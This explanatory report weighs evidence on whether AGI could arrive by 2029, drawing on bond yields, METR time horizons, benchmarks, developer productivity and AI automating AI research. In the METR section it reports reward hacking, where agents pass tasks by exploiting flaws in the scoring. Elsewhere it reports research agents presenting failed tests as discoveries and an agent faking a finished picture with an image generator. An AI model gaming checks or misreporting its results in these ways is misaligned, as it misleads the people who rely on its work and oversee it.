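Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is how impatient people are, *g* is the growth rate of consumption per person, and *γ* measures how quickly the benefit of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. If *γ* is 1, someone twice as rich gets half as much benefit from an extra dollar.

With *ρ* at 1%, *γ* at 1 and growth of 1.5% a year, the real interest rate is 2.5%. If everyone were certain that growth would be 20% a year, the rate would be 21%.

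Nobody is certain, so a bond's price has to reflect several possible futures. Take a bond that makes a single payment ten years from now, adjusted for inflation. Suppose there is a 25% chance that AGI arrives after three years and raises growth to 20% a year, and a 75% chance that growth stays at 1.5%. (All rates here are continuously compounded.) The calculation goes as follows:

1. Without AGI, the interest rate is 2.5% for ten years, which adds up to 0.25. A payment of $1 is worth *e*^(−0.25), or about 78 cents today.
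2. With AGI, the interest rate is 2.5% for three years and 21% for seven, which adds up to 1.545. The same payment is worth *e*^(−1.545), or about 21 cents today.
3. The bond's price is 0.75 × 78 + 0.25 × 21, or about 64 cents.
4. A bond that costs 64 cents and pays $1 in ten years has a yield of 4.5% a year.

This table repeats the calculation for other probabilities, for a smaller increase in growth, and for the possibility that AI kills everyone after three years.

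| Chance that it happens after three years | Yield if growth rises to 5% | Yield if growth rises to 20% | Yield if everyone dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 2.7% | 3.3% | 3.6% |
| 25% | 3.1% | 4.5% | 5.4% |
| 50% | 3.7% | 7.0% | 9.4% |

A small chance of explosive growth raises the yield to less than the probability-weighted average of the yields with and without AGI, which would be 5.7% for a 25% chance of 20% growth. This is because people value the payment most in the futures where AGI doesn't arrive and they still need the money.

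Ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded roughly 2% for much of 2025. Under the table's assumptions, that is too low to be consistent with a substantial chance of explosive growth or extinction by 2029. But the result is sensitive to those assumptions. If people aren't impatient at all (*ρ* = 0), the ordinary yield falls to 1.5%, and a 2% yield would fit a 7% chance of 20% growth. Economists don't know the right value of *ρ* to within a percentage point, so they can't use a yield alone to tell a zero chance from a 7% chance, though it is more useful for ruling out a 50% chance.

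A higher yield wouldn't prove that investors expect AGI, either. If they were certain of one extra percentage point of growth every year, which would be a large but fairly ordinary productivity boom, the yield would rise from 2.5% to 3.5%. A 13% chance of 20% growth from the end of 2029 would have the same effect. Citi finds that investors have partly priced in an AI boom, but this could be an ordinary productivity boom rather than AGI.

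### Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's argument

The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish used this reasoning in *AGI and the EMH* (2023) to challenge people who expect AGI soon. The EMH, or efficient-market hypothesis, holds that prices already reflect the information available to investors. They pointed out that AGI arriving early should raise real interest rates whether AI turns out well or disastrously, and that interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. This implies that either transformative AI is further away than many in the field believe or market prices are badly wrong.

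Their argument depends on interest rates behaving as the equation predicts. In a later paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, they compared countries' inflation-linked bonds with surveys of expected growth. Long-term real rates tended to be higher where people expected faster growth. This supports the direction of the effect, but their data covered only ordinary growth rates. Nobody has observed how bond investors behave when they expect an economy to grow by 20% a year.

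Anyone who thinks the market is wrong can try to profit from it. If a ten-year bond of the kind in the example yields 2%, and investors become convinced that the right yield is 4.5%, its price falls by 22%. A trader who had borrowed the bond and sold it before the fall could then buy it back at the lower price. Since such trades could make a lot of money, it is fair to ask why well-informed believers in early AGI haven't already pushed yields up.

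Bond prices may not reflect forecasts of AGI for several reasons. The market for government debt is enormous, and the people who think about AGI every day control very little of the money in it. Central banks and pension funds hold many of the bonds for reasons that have little to do with growth forecasts. A trader who is right about AGI but a few years early can run out of money while waiting. A bet on AGI also pays off only if other investors change their minds while money is still useful. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone without warning can't profit afterwards, although they could borrow now and spend the money.

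A more basic objection is that AGI might not make consumption grow so fast. Investors could expect AI to match people at cognitive work by 2029 and still think that regulation, construction delays and slow adoption will hold growth to 3% or 4% for years. Yields would then rise only a little. Low yields are therefore much stronger evidence against imminent explosive growth than against AGI. Hassabis's standard for AGI, for example, concerns what a system can do and requires no particular rate of economic growth.

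The equation also treats the whole population as one average person, so it leaves out who gets richer. If the owners of a few AI companies received most of the gains and workers feared for their wages, millions of people might save *more*, which would push interest rates down. AI could also create new things worth saving for. Money would be more valuable in 2035 if it could then buy an extra 20 healthy years of life, so someone who expected this might save heavily despite expecting to be rich.

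Other influences could raise yields even if investors do not expect AGI. Governments may borrow more, for instance. AI companies are also borrowing heavily to build data centres, as AllMind AI notes, and this increases demand for loans even if the data centres prove a poor investment.

### Why share prices are a poorer test

The sharp rise in technology share prices may look like evidence that investors expect AGI. In 2024 the ten largest companies made up 38% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, according to Master and colleagues. This was the highest proportion in more than a century of data, and technology companies dominated the top of the list.

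But faster growth has two opposite effects on the price of shares as a whole. Companies' future profits increase, while higher interest rates reduce what those profits are worth today. If dividends grow at the same rate as consumption forever, the price of shares relative to this year's dividends is

price ÷ dividend = 1 ÷ (*r* − *g*) = 1 ÷ (*ρ* + (*γ* − 1)*g*)

If *γ* is 1, growth does not affect the ratio. If *γ* is 2 and *ρ* is 1%, raising growth from 1.5% to 5% cuts the ratio from 40 to about 17. Investors could therefore expect explosive growth and still pay less for each dollar of current dividends, and expecting extinction would also lower share prices.

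Shares in one company can rise simply because investors expect it to take a larger part of the world's profits. This probably explains much of the concentration in the S&P 500. A buyer of Nvidia shares is betting on strong demand for chips, which could last for decades with or without AGI.

### Bond yields around model releases

Researchers can avoid guessing the ordinary level of interest rates by watching how rates change when news about AI comes out. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, measured how US bond yields changed around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. If a release persuaded investors that explosive growth or catastrophe was more likely, long-term yields should have risen.

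Andrews and Farboodi found that long-term yields fell on average, with large and statistically significant declines for ordinary government bonds, inflation-linked government bonds and corporate bonds. Yields stayed lower for weeks. Because inflation-linked yields also fell, lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation. In terms of the equation, investors seem to have lowered their forecasts of growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely, whether extinction or an economy of extraordinary abundance. Greater uncertainty about growth could also have reduced yields by encouraging people to save as a precaution, but Andrews and Farboodi didn't find that this drove their results.

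Even an impressive new model could make investors less hopeful about growth if it was slightly worse than the rumours had led them to expect. Companies advertise their models and journalists write about them months in advance, so yields on the release day should respond only to the surprise. A new model might also have reassured people who had feared something dangerous.

A greater difficulty is that bond yields move constantly for reasons unrelated to AI. If they typically rise or fall by 0.06 percentage points a day, the net change over 20 trading days would usually be about 0.27 points in either direction. Averaging over 15 releases would reduce this to about 0.07 points, so even an average fall of 0.1 points over four weeks could easily be chance. The noise in a one-day average would be only about 0.015 points, so an immediate reaction is much easier to detect than a lasting one. AI companies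 also tend to release models within weeks of each other, so the same report on inflation or jobs can affect the results for several releases.

Even if the measured effect is real, it reflects a change in investors' expectations, not their level. Yields would fall whether a disappointing model cut the perceived chance of AGI by 2029 from 30% to 28% or from 3% to 1%. The result is compatible with Citi's view that investors have already priced in some benefit from AI, because expectations can remain higher than they were before ChatGPT even after a series of small disappointments.

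The releases that Andrews and Farboodi studied also came before AI's large gains in mathematics and coding. METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic would be a more direct test of beliefs about AGI, because it dealt with how fast AI is improving itself and surprised several well-known forecasters. But it is a single event, and yields would have to move a lot within a day or two for anyone to separate its effect from the usual noise.

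## Tests of what AI systems can do

Tests record what an AI system did on particular tasks on a particular date, so their results are harder to dispute than the beliefs reflected in surveys, markets and statements by company heads. In 2026, AI systems went from failing some very hard tests to passing them within months. But no test for AGI is generally accepted, so forecasters have to judge how much each result reveals about untested abilities.

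### How METR measures a time horizon

METR grades tasks by how long they take people, which puts a ten-second question and a two-day programming project on the same scale. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has clear instructions and a result that a program can check.
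2. It pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed.
3. The AI gets suitable tools and six attempts at each task.
4. METR fits a curve that shows how the AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

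*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *H*)ᵏ)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *H* is the 50% horizon, and *k* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Claude Mythos Preview had horizons of about 16 hours at 50% success and 3.1 hours at 80%, so its *k* is about 0.85. With these values, the curve gives its horizon at any other success rate.

| Success rate | Length of task, in human time |
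|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3.1 hours |
| 95% | about 29 minutes |
| 99% | about 4 minutes |

METR doesn't publish the last two figures. Measuring them properly would require many more short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. Still, the figures help explain why people can disagree so much about one model. A programmer who checks all the AI's output can give it a day's work and throw away the failures, but a company that needs it to be right 99 times out of 100 can trust it with only a few minutes' work. METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow about as fast as the 50% horizon.

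A 16-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that horizon is an average across tasks, and the AI's chance of success varies from one task to another. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so running it again would help only with that last group.

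### The series from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

| Model | Date | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes (1.6–6.9) | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1.0 hours (0.5–1.8) | – |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours (1.2–3.4) | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours (2.0–8.0) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
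| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | At least 16 hours | 3.1 hours |

The figures up to GPT-5 come from METR (2026), which introduced a new version of the test in January. Those for the next three models come from METR's later data file, as listed in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Between the two, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 from 5.3 hours to 4.9. The earlier figures may also be slightly too high.

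*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Other estimates of the doubling time are much shorter, depending on the starting year and the version of the test.

| Version of the test | Models since | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
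| 2025 | 2023 | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| 2025 | 2024 | 109 days | 10 times |
| 2026 | 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| 2026 | 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

For the 2026 version, METR added 73 tasks, dropped 15 and revised 53. The old and new estimates covered mostly the same models, but estimated growth since 2024 rose from tenfold to seventeenfold a year. The choice of tasks therefore greatly affects the measured trend.

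The faster estimates are still probably better guides to the next few years than the average since 2019. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress on several measures clearly sped up around when companies released the first reasoning models in 2024. These models work through a problem at length before answering. Companies train them largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from feedback on its answers.

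The acceleration could be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, put the growth at about tenfold a year but predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. A company can multiply its spending on reinforcement learning quickly while that spending is a small part of its computing budget, but once it is a large part, it can't grow much faster than the whole budget. The series shows no sign of a slowdown up to Claude Mythos Preview.

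METR's curve assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and analysed 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks. Difficulty barely increased as task length rose from about two minutes to 30, though METR's assumption was close to correct elsewhere. Extending an AI's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

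GPT-4 was near the bottom of this easy stretch and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was beyond the top of it, so much of AI's measured growth between 2023 and early 2025 was easy to achieve. But growth stayed fast afterwards, with the horizon doubling about every four months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5. If Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was exactly 16 hours, the horizon doubled about every three and a half months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos Preview. Fithian's result is a good reason to distrust the growth rate for 2024, but it doesn't justify returning to the earlier estimate of a doubling every seven months.

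### Where the measurement breaks down

METR can locate a model's horizon only if the test includes tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't. The 2026 version has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR timed people on only five of them and estimated the lengths of the others. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, and the original 95% interval for its horizon ran from five hours to 66. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that David Rein of METR stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy". METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so the figure for Claude Mythos Preview reflects the test's limits more than the model's ability.

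METR's human times are probably too long, because the professionals it times start each task with no background knowledge, like a new hire or a freelancer. An employee who already knows the project could finish much sooner, so an AI with a 16-hour horizon can't necessarily do two days of that employee's work.

Tasks with automatic scoring are also tidier than most jobs. A program can check whether code runs fast enough, but not whether a colleague would find it easy to maintain. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks. They also scored substantially lower when METR judged their work as a whole rather than only by automatic checks.

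AI agents sometimes pass a task by exploiting a flaw in its scoring, a practice known as reward hacking. METR searches for suspicious attempts, and several people review them before deciding whether to change the score. These decisions can greatly affect the measured time horizon. Suppose an AI passes half of the 16-hour tasks, but a fifth of its passes are cheats. Counting those as failures lowers its success rate to 40%. If success falls with task length as steeply as it did for Claude Mythos Preview, the 50% horizon drops from 16 hours to about 10.

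None of these horizons applies to work in general. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends but very different horizons in other areas, including self-driving and computer use, though with less reliable data. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. If AI's horizon in some kind of work is a hundredth of its horizon in software, it needs between six and seven doublings to reach software's current horizon, or just over two years at four months each.

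The time horizon chart doesn't show that AGI is close, though some enthusiasts claim it does. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) notes that the chart also doesn't measure how many jobs AI can replace, and that MIT Technology Review called it "the most misunderstood graph in AI".

### Measurements since September 2026

In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. METR had access to the model for ten working days and used five tasks. One was a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and another involved rating conceptual arguments. METR wanted to find out whether the model would dramatically speed up research at Anthropic, so it chose a narrower set of tasks than a general test would need. METR wrote the first draft of the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

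On 20 November, METR published a larger update with tasks that take people far longer than the earlier ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's reporting. This removes the explanation that AI did well in the earlier trend only because METR had run out of long tasks.

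Some people estimate new models' horizons from their scores on other tests. Naam describes a rule of thumb in which the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the most powerful available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. His estimate is plausible, but it assumes the relationship holds for tasks much longer than those used to establish it.

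METR's November report on Anthropic used the same index. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). This is strong evidence of faster progress on benchmarks, but it doesn't identify the cause.

### Three tests that AI learned to pass

METR's tests are mostly about software. Three other benchmarks cover learning unfamiliar rules, advanced mathematics and operating a computer.

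| Test | Date | Best AI score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% | Release of the test |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | 30.2% | Claude Opus 5 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | 62.7% | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | 99.9% | GPT-6 Astra, harness with OpenAI's features |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | About 5% | Original 50 problems |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | September 2026 | 97.6% | GPT-6 Astra, corrected set of 43 problems |
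| OSWorld | April 2024 | 12% | Original 369 tasks |
| OSWorld | September 2025 | 61% | Claude Sonnet 4.5, revised tasks |
| OSWorld | March 2026 | 75% | GPT-5.4, revised tasks |

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions. Players have to discover the rules and the goal by experimenting, and their score depends partly on how few moves they use. People can solve all of the games.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same day. A *harness* is the software that shows a model what is happening and carries out its moves. The harness for the higher score used OpenAI's features for managing the model's *context*, the text and images it can draw on at any moment. ARC Prize uses the lower score to compare models. The higher score is a real result for the whole system, and an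 employer wouldn't care which part handled the memory, but the difference between the two scores should not be treated as a sudden improvement in the model.

FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level problems with answers that a computer can check. Epoch AI, which runs it, corrected the full FrontierMath collection in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of the problems, so the two scores come from slightly different tests. The errors can't explain most of the rise, because even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58%, far above the earlier score of 5%. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra later solved the only problem that no AI had yet solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer distinguish between the best systems.

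OSWorld tests whether an AI can operate ordinary programs with a mouse and keyboard, for example to edit a spreadsheet or change a setting. People completed about 72% of the tasks in the original test, and OpenAI reported a slightly higher score for its own model, GPT-5.4. Most of the tasks are short, and the AI doesn't have to decide which tasks are worth doing.

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on a test with "AGI" in its name, but ARC Prize did not claim that the system was AGI. Failing such a test is much stronger evidence against AGI than passing is for it. Suppose you think a new system has a 10% chance of being AGI, and you expect an AGI to pass 99% of the time and a lesser system to pass half the time. A failure should lower your estimate to about 0.2%, while a pass should raise it only to 18%.

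Once a benchmark becomes well known, less capable systems are more likely to pass it, because AI companies can practise on similar problems and adapt their software to the format. Each later pass is therefore weaker evidence of general ability. The speed of improvement is more informative for a forecast of 2029. AI systems went from solving almost none of ARC-AGI-3 to solving most of it in less than six months, which suggests that companies can close a gap in ability quickly once there is a test for it with a clear score.

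### A score for AGI itself

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues score AI systems against a well-educated adult. They give ten points to each of ten abilities drawn from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, so a system that matched the adult in all ten would score 100%.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
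| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The total rose by 30 points in 29 months, and at the same pace the remaining 43 points would take until early 2029. That projection assumes that AI will start to improve in memory storage, memory retrieval and speed as quickly as it improved at everything else. These three areas account for 23 of the remaining points, and GPT-5 did no better in them than GPT-4.

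In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Adam Khoja, who helped write the definition, and Laura Hiscott gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 and 80% by 2030. If the chance rises evenly between those years, it is about 65% by 2029. They expected ordinary engineering to solve most of the remaining problems, but thought long-term memory would probably need a breakthrough. Their probabilities are personal estimates and don't follow from the scoring system alone.

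Progress in mathematics since then does not change the total. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics when the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 was about 5%, because the standard is a well-educated adult, not a research mathematician. That standard is sensible for a definition based on breadth, but it means that some of the most impressive results of 2026 are not evidence of progress on the 43 missing points.

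The equal weights are harder to defend. Hendrycks and colleagues chose them to reward breadth, but there is no reason to think hearing and long-term memory matter equally for most work. GPT-5 would score 44% if storing memories counted for 30 points and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 70 equally, and zero if the ten scores were multiplied instead of added.

Multiplying the scores is too harsh, since a person who can't hear is still a general intelligence. For memory, though, multiplying is closer to the truth than adding. An employee who forgot every conversation overnight would lose only ten points on this scale, but couldn't learn a job, keep track of a long project or build a relationship with a client. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this, and compare a system that scores 90% without long-term memory to someone with amnesia. A developer can partly make up for the missing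 memory by giving an AI a very large context or a file of notes. How much this can compensate is one of the main disagreements about AGI by 2029.

### What the tests support for 2029

The evidence is strongest for computer tasks with clear instructions and results that a program can check. Even at METR's slowest published growth rate, the 50% horizon would grow roughly a hundredfold between spring 2026 and the end of 2029. It would be surprising if AI couldn't complete most software projects of this kind by then.

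Reliability is less certain. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November and tested it on AA-AnalystAgent, a set of questions about real spreadsheets and reports. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the model answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. If the questions were equally difficult, this would mean a 91% success rate on each attempt. But the model got at least one of the five answers wrong on three questions out of eight, often enough that somebody would need to check all its work.

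AI is also weaker at tasks that require judgement. In METR's November update, models designed new tests of AI, but according to Newsroom America, METR's researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The test designs have improved. A year ago METR rated the best ones "clearly below the bar", and it rated those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above" it. But two grades aren't enough to calculate a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on this kind of task to remain hard to establish.

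Judgement is difficult for METR to measure and for developers to train with reinforcement learning, because both require a way to tell whether an attempt succeeded. It may take a year to find out whether a research direction was a good choice. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration since 2024 may not extend to tasks where success is this hard to check. If it doesn't, AI could have a time horizon of many months in programming by 2029 and still need people to decide what to program.

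These tests are even less informative about learning over long periods. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, and an AI can play ARC-AGI-3 or complete an OSWorld task without remembering anything from the previous week. A system could get full marks on all of them and be no better at a job after six months than on its first day. Testing this would mean giving an AI the same job for months and measuring whether it improved, which is expensive, and slow compared with the few weeks between new model releases.

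Of these tests, only METR's rough comparison with self-driving covers physical work. This gap doesn't affect forecasts that define AGI by cognitive ability, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, but it matters a great deal for forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the AI Impacts standard. A perfect score in mathematics and computer use is very weak evidence that a machine will be able to repair a boiler by 2029.

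## Evidence from real work, research automation and supply limits

If AI is on course to match people at all cognitive work by 2029, it should already be making a large difference in the jobs it does best. Software development is a good test because developers adopted AI early and their tools record nearly everything they do. AI now helps them write several times as much code as before, but the amount of finished software has grown much less.

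### How much more developers finish

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. The company measured output in *pull requests*, sets of code changes that a developer submits for review before they go into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

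Some of that increase might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and adjusted for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods gave increases of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level, though He and colleagues argue that these methods miss gains that build up with practice. Developers produced about 12% more when they first adopted AI, and the rest of the gain came over the following months.

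People also checked less of the code. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of their changes, so there was no obvious collapse in quality. But part of the gain probably depended on the company accepting less human review, which a bank or a hospital might refuse.

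The company was also an unusually good place to use AI. It did not limit spending on AI tools, and much of its code was recent. AI adoption raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an effect too small to distinguish from chance. Many large organisations depend on much older software.

A larger study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), examined what happens after developers write code. It used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their work, and matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

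| What Demirer and colleagues counted | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions ready for users) | 1.3 |

Their explanation is that people still have to review, combine and release the code, so human work becomes the bottleneck. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for the human work that follows it. A simple version with one stage of coding, one of review and equal weights is

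output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

where each quantity starts at 1 and the power of −3 comes from the elasticity. If AI multiplies the amount of code by 2.8 and review doesn't change, output rises by 24%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. But if AI multiplied the amount of code by 2.8 and also doubled the capacity for review, output would reach about 2.3 times its original level.

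The small rise in releases is therefore weaker evidence against AGI by 2029 than it looks. In a process like this, AI can improve for years with little effect on the final product, then have a large effect soon after it learns to do the last few stages. The small rise does show that AI couldn't yet do those stages well enough, or that people weren't willing to let it.

More software doesn't necessarily mean more useful software. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them. The extra apps may be bad, or people may not have found them yet.

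Some early signs of an effect on hiring have appeared. Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, estimated how exposed US companies are to AI agents by measuring how closely their share prices follow weekly use of agents, then compared these estimates with 34.8 million job advertisements. Companies with exposure one standard deviation higher had 2.1% lower growth in advertisements over the next six months and 3.2% lower over nine, mainly in non-senior jobs. Share prices are an indirect measure of exposure, since investors may sell shares in a company they expect to struggle for other reasons. Even at face value, these differences are far smaller than one would expect from machines that could replace most office workers.

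### Paid freelance projects

Most of the evidence from real work concerns programming, which AI does unusually well. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* covers a much wider range of work, including architecture, animation, audio and product design. It contains 240 projects that freelancers had completed on the website Upwork, half of which took more than 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the AI's work with the freelancer's, and the AI succeeds if a reasonable client would accept its version as at least equally good.

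The best AI succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index came out. Less than eight months later, Anthropic's Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Part of the improvement came from a better set-up. The newer models could use more than 30 professional programs, and a separate AI agent criticised their drafts. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other new models.

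A rough way to extend this trend is to use odds (successes per failure), because a percentage can't exceed 100%. The odds rose about 7.3-fold, from 0.026 to 0.19. If they kept rising at that pace from mid-2026, AI would succeed on half the projects by early 2027 and on 90% by late 2027. Reaching 90% by the end of 2029 would require only a little over a third of the recent pace.

This is one of the better pieces of evidence that a date near 2029 is possible, but it relies on two scores and assumes that the hardest projects pose no special obstacle. AI still has basic problems with some of them. Asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a bathroom, GPT-5.5 built a crude 3D model and then faked the finished picture with an image generator. AI still could not do some projects that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, and the Center for AI Safety found that AI's success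 rate did not fall as projects took people longer. This makes it hard to turn METR's time horizons into a date for AI that can do remote work in general.

The Decoder's headline, *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, is slightly too broad. The index uses only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, and it leaves out physical work and anything that requires talking to the client. The last exclusion matters because a freelancer who couldn't ask clients to clarify their requests would probably lose a lot of business.

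### AI doing AI research

AGI could still arrive by 2029 even if real work in most professions lags behind AI's abilities for years. Most forecasts for 2027 to 2029 depend on one profession, AI research, because AI that speeds up its own development could then learn the others sooner.

Most of the evidence about AI research comes from the companies that sell the AI. The first figure in this table comes from Anthropic's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. The others are company figures collected in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

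| Measure | Change | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic, using its own models as raters |
| Code added per Anthropic engineer per day | About 8 times as much in spring 2026 as in 2024 | Anthropic |
| How often Claude made better research decisions than people | 50% for 2025 models, 64% in April 2026 | Anthropic |
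| Share of research computing spent on running coding AI | 100-fold rise in six months | OpenAI |

The 26% is the share of work that Claude leads under human supervision, not the amount by which Anthropic's research has sped up. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and had no effect on the rest, research would go 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The real speed-up could be lower, because Claude takes time and people have to supervise it, or higher, because it also helps with the other 74%. Even if Anthropic's models overstate their own contribution, the rise in six months is still striking, unless the overstatement grew over the same period.

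OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By OpenAI's own measurements, the system could do well-defined research tasks that take a skilled person a few days, while people still chose what to research. People had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

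*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, tested AI agents on a harder kind of task. Researchers who had written two unpublished papers gave their research questions to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional computing power for experiments, and internet access, but could not see the original findings. The same researchers then graded the agents' papers as if they had been submitted to a leading conference.

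They rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without help, but their judgement was poor. They tested good ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the failures as discoveries. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with over half the model budget unspent. They asked other AIs for criticism but mostly responded by adding caveats. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways.

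Two papers are a very small sample, and the judges knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own methods. Companies have since released stronger models. The results also don't contradict OpenAI's claim, because a good intern can complete a well-defined task without being able to tell whether a research question is worth a year's work. A fully automated researcher would need both abilities.

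### When a feedback loop sustains itself

AI can speed up AI research without causing an intelligence explosion. What matters is whether each improvement leads to a further improvement at least as large. Cunningham and colleagues express this as

strength of the loop = *a* × *b* × *c*

- *a* is how much algorithms improve for each 1% of extra research effort. Algorithms and research effort both roughly tripled each year, so they set this at 1.
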